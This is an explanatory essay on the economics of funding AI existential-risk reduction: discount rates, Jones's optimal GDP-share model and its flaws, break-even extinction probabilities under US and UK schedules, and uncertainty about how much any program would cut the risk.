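In 2023, a reader of an early online version of Shulman and Thornley's paper objected that they had used too little of what American guidance allows. The reader pointed to OMB's new draft of Circular A-4, which proposed a 1.7% discount rate, with lower rates for distant years, and allowed for later generations, effects abroad and people's aversion to risk.

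At 1.7%, the benefit rises from $646 billion to $1,073 billion. The ratio of benefits to costs would rise less, from 1.6 to 2.2, if the program displaced investment and the shadow price of capital were 1.2, because the cost would then rise to $480 billion. Counting foreign lives at the American value would multiply the benefit by about 25. Shulman and Thornley discuss foreigners mainly as a reason for other governments to share the cost. They say that a $1 trillion program that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a coalition.

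The objection about probabilities was stronger. The reader doubted that forecasts from prediction markets and the existential risk community would survive public comment, OIRA review and a lawsuit, and instead recommended break-even analysis, which requires no such forecast.

In a short reply, one of the two thanked the reader and did not dispute any of this. The 2025 version of the chapter still uses 7% and 3%, which are the official rates again. Using the least favorable official rate is a sensible way to argue that a program passes, because one with up-front costs that passes at 7% also passes at any lower rate.

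### A share of national income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much of its income a country should spend each year on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. He counts only people alive now and values an average American life at $10 million, which falls to $7.5 million by the time of the danger because people will be ten years older. His discount rate is about 1%. Spending can remove at most half of the danger:

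remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93 × s)

Here s is the share of GDP the country spends each year for ten years. Spending 10% a year, or one full year of GDP in total, removes half of the avoidable part of the risk. Jones concludes that the best share is 15.8%, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

The discount rate again affects the result only through the ten-year delay. With an official rate of 7%, the best share of GDP to spend in Jones's equation is 9.6%. It is 13.2% at 3.5%, 13.7% at 3% and 14.8% at 2%. In Jones's own tests, changing other inputs moves the answer as much or more. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best share falls to 5.9%. If he adds one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5%.

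However, spending 15.8% of income a year fails a simple cost-benefit test on Jones's own figures. Over ten years it would cost 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at the $56,000 a year he uses. The resulting 0.33-point cut in risk is worth about $23,000, at $7.5 million per life discounted over ten years at 1%. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones finds that removing all the avoidable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, then treats that 60% as a share the country could pay in each of ten years.

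If the equation counts the cost in all ten years, even the first dollar of spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best share of GDP to spend is zero. No discount rate changes that, since the first dollar buys only 47 cents' worth even with no discounting. But at a 5% chance of extinction, the best share would be about 8%. The country should therefore still spend a lot if the risk is several times larger than Jones assumes, or if safety spending works much better.

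Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, in which the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% and was zero in a third of the runs. These results have the same problem. Gilson (2026) repeated the average in an account of Jones's work and put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates what risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI that raises growth to 30% a year. At a 3% discount rate, it finds that society should develop such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If the main danger comes fifty years later, because people cannot correct the AI's behavior, the highest acceptable chance is 1.2%.

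Discounting explains nearly all of the difference between the two limits. The discount factor for year 50 at 3% is 0.228, and 0.28% ÷ 0.228 = 1.23%. With the same delay, the limit for the later danger would be almost thirty times the limit for the immediate one at a 7% rate, and 2.7 times at 2%.

Their 3% is a discount rate on welfare, though, not on money like the American 3%. It therefore corresponds to pure time preference, which HM Treasury sets at 0.5%. By the Ramsey rule, the matching rate on money at 30% growth would be 3% + 1.5 × 30% = 48%.

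### Estimates that count the whole future

Older estimates mostly counted everyone who might ever live. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal judge, used the value of a statistical life to argue that preventing catastrophes is worth a great deal. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, applied the idea to asteroids and counted all future human lives. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, he assumed that asteroid defense would be 50% effective. The Lifeboat Foundation gives his result as about $2.50 per life-year saved.

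If Matheny's life-years are undiscounted and spread evenly over a million years, discounting them at 3% raises the cost from $2.50 to $75,000 per life-year, because one continuously filled place in the population then counts as 33.3 life-years instead of a million. At 7%, the cost is $175,000. Asteroid defense would still be worth buying at the benchmark's $500,000 per life-year, but that value would be about 3 to 7 times the cost instead of 200,000 times.

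The same adjustment reverses some of the results in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The paper assumes that $250 billion of spending lowers the risk of extinction from biological weapons by 1% of its existing level, and that extinction would destroy 10^16 life-years, about the number lived by a population of 10 billion over a million years. Its three models use different probabilities of extinction over a century. The table applies official rates as if the catastrophe were immediate, which overstates the value of the spending.

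| Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, undiscounted | US 2023 schedule | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 0.05% to 2% | $0.13–$5 | $2,200–$89,000 | $3,800–$150,000 | $8,800–$350,000 |
| Model 2: 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $550,000–$28 million | $940,000–$47 million | $2.2–109 million |
| Model 3: 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–$50 | $320,000–$890,000 | $540,000–$1.5 million | $1.3–3.5 million |

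Without discounting, the spending looks highly cost-effective in all three models. At 3%, the cost per life-year is below $500,000 only in Model 1, which has the highest risk. The reviewers' British schedule gives nearly the same costs as the 3% column. For estimates like these, whether to discount at all matters much more than which official rate is used.

Matheny also argued that even if humanity expected to die out within a generation, the values ordinarily placed on a human life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020).

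### Giving up 1% of GDP for ten years

A much costlier measure tests the benchmark harder. Suppose the United States gives up 1% of its GDP, about $300 billion, every year for ten years, starting a year from now. The money could go on safety research, or it could be output that the country loses by slowing AI development. The present value of the cost is $2.6 trillion at 3% and $2.1 trillion at 7%. Each year of the country's existence is worth $170 trillion in the benchmark, so the break-even probability at 3% is

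$2.56 trillion / ($170 trillion × 33.3) = 0.045%

The table also gives the threshold for a catastrophe at the end of the ten years, a timing that suits a decade-long program better. The last column counts only the people that catastrophe would kill, who would otherwise have 40 years left to live on average.

| Schedule | Catastrophe now, everyone counted | In ten years, everyone counted | In ten years, only people killed |
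|---|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 0.087% (1 in 1,200) | 0.17% (1 in 590) | 0.18% (1 in 550) |
| US, 3% | 0.045% (1 in 2,200) | 0.061% (1 in 1,600) | 0.088% (1 in 1,100) |
| US, 2023 schedule (revoked) | 0.028% (1 in 3,600) | 0.033% (1 in 3,000) | 0.071% (1 in 1,400) |
| UK, until October 2026 | 0.049% (1 in 2,000) | 0.068% (1 in 1,500) | 0.095% (1 in 1,000) |
| UK, reviewers' full proposal | 0.043% (1 in 2,300) | 0.058% (1 in 1,700) | 0.086% (1 in 1,200) |

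Most published estimates of the danger are far above these thresholds. Ord's figure of about 1% per decade matches Jones's baseline. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from advanced AI before 2070 at more than 10%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

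If the risk of catastrophe over the decade is 1%, the measure has to remove about 6% of that risk to break even at a 3% discount rate, and 17% at 7%. If the risk is 5%, the required shares are 1.2% and 3.4%. If it is below 0.061%, the measure would cost more than it is worth at 3% even if it removed the risk entirely. Some experts' estimates are that low. Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that individual estimates go down to the odds of a civilization-ending asteroid strike, about 1 in 700,000 a year.

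These comparisons favor the measure somewhat, because the break-even probability counts only deaths, while some of the published estimates include other outcomes. Ord and Carlsmith estimated existential risk, which includes permanent loss of humanity's potential without mass death, and respondents in an earlier survey of the same kind gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in one such survey changed implausibly with small changes in the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his slides on Jones's work, the Federal Reserve economist Lashkari also lists overconfidence and framing among the possible biases in the researchers' forecasts.

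### Why nobody knows how large the cut would be

For a catastrophe in ten years, with everyone counted, the required cuts in risk under the official schedules in the table are within a factor of about two of each other, except at the 7% rate. There is no comparable range for the likely effect of a $300 billion-a-year program, because nobody has measured how much any safety program changes the chance of extinction.

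The published figures for this effect are assumptions. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit present evidence, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They prefer a figure five times as large. In his simulations, Jones picks a random value between zero and 100% for the share of the risk that spending can remove. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 92.4% of survey participants thought that humanity could lower the risk at least slightly, but that is an opinion about whether the effect exists and doesn't estimate its size.

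The expected cut in risk can depend heavily on a small chance of great success. Suppose the risk is 1% and officials think the measure costing 1% of GDP has a 50% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of removing a twentieth of the risk and a 10% chance of removing half. The expected cut is 0.07 percentage points, just enough to break even at a 3% discount rate. If the chance of removing half is 5% and the chance of doing nothing is 55%, the expected cut is 0.045 points and the measure no longer breaks even. Few people could justify choosing 10% over 5% for a technology that does not exist yet.

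How much a program reduces risk also depends on what else governments do. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. Two programs would each halve one of those chances. The first program adopted would cut the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but the second would cut it only from 0.5% to 0.25%.

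Efforts to reduce the risk could even increase it. One reader commenting on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) observed that people who try to reduce the risk from AI often accuse each other of increasing it. Chevalier raises a similar worry about governments. If the United States restricts AI development at home, poorer countries that want the economic gains may take more risks themselves, and if it funds safety research, they may leave the funding to others. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast companies develop AI, which makes the cost hard to estimate too.

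Asteroid defense rests on better evidence. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, which showed that the method can work. Chevalier guesses that American efforts since 2015 have halved the risk of a devastating impact. By her estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of losing its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

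Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may not understand very small probabilities. The low value of life implied by the spending is weak evidence for either explanation, because a government that gets protection for little money has not shown that it would refuse to pay more. Her estimate of that value also assumes that each further billion would have bought as much safety as the last, which she grants may be wrong. At $7.5 million per life, the $3 billion would have been worth spending even if it had cut the probability of extinction by only 1 in 850,000.
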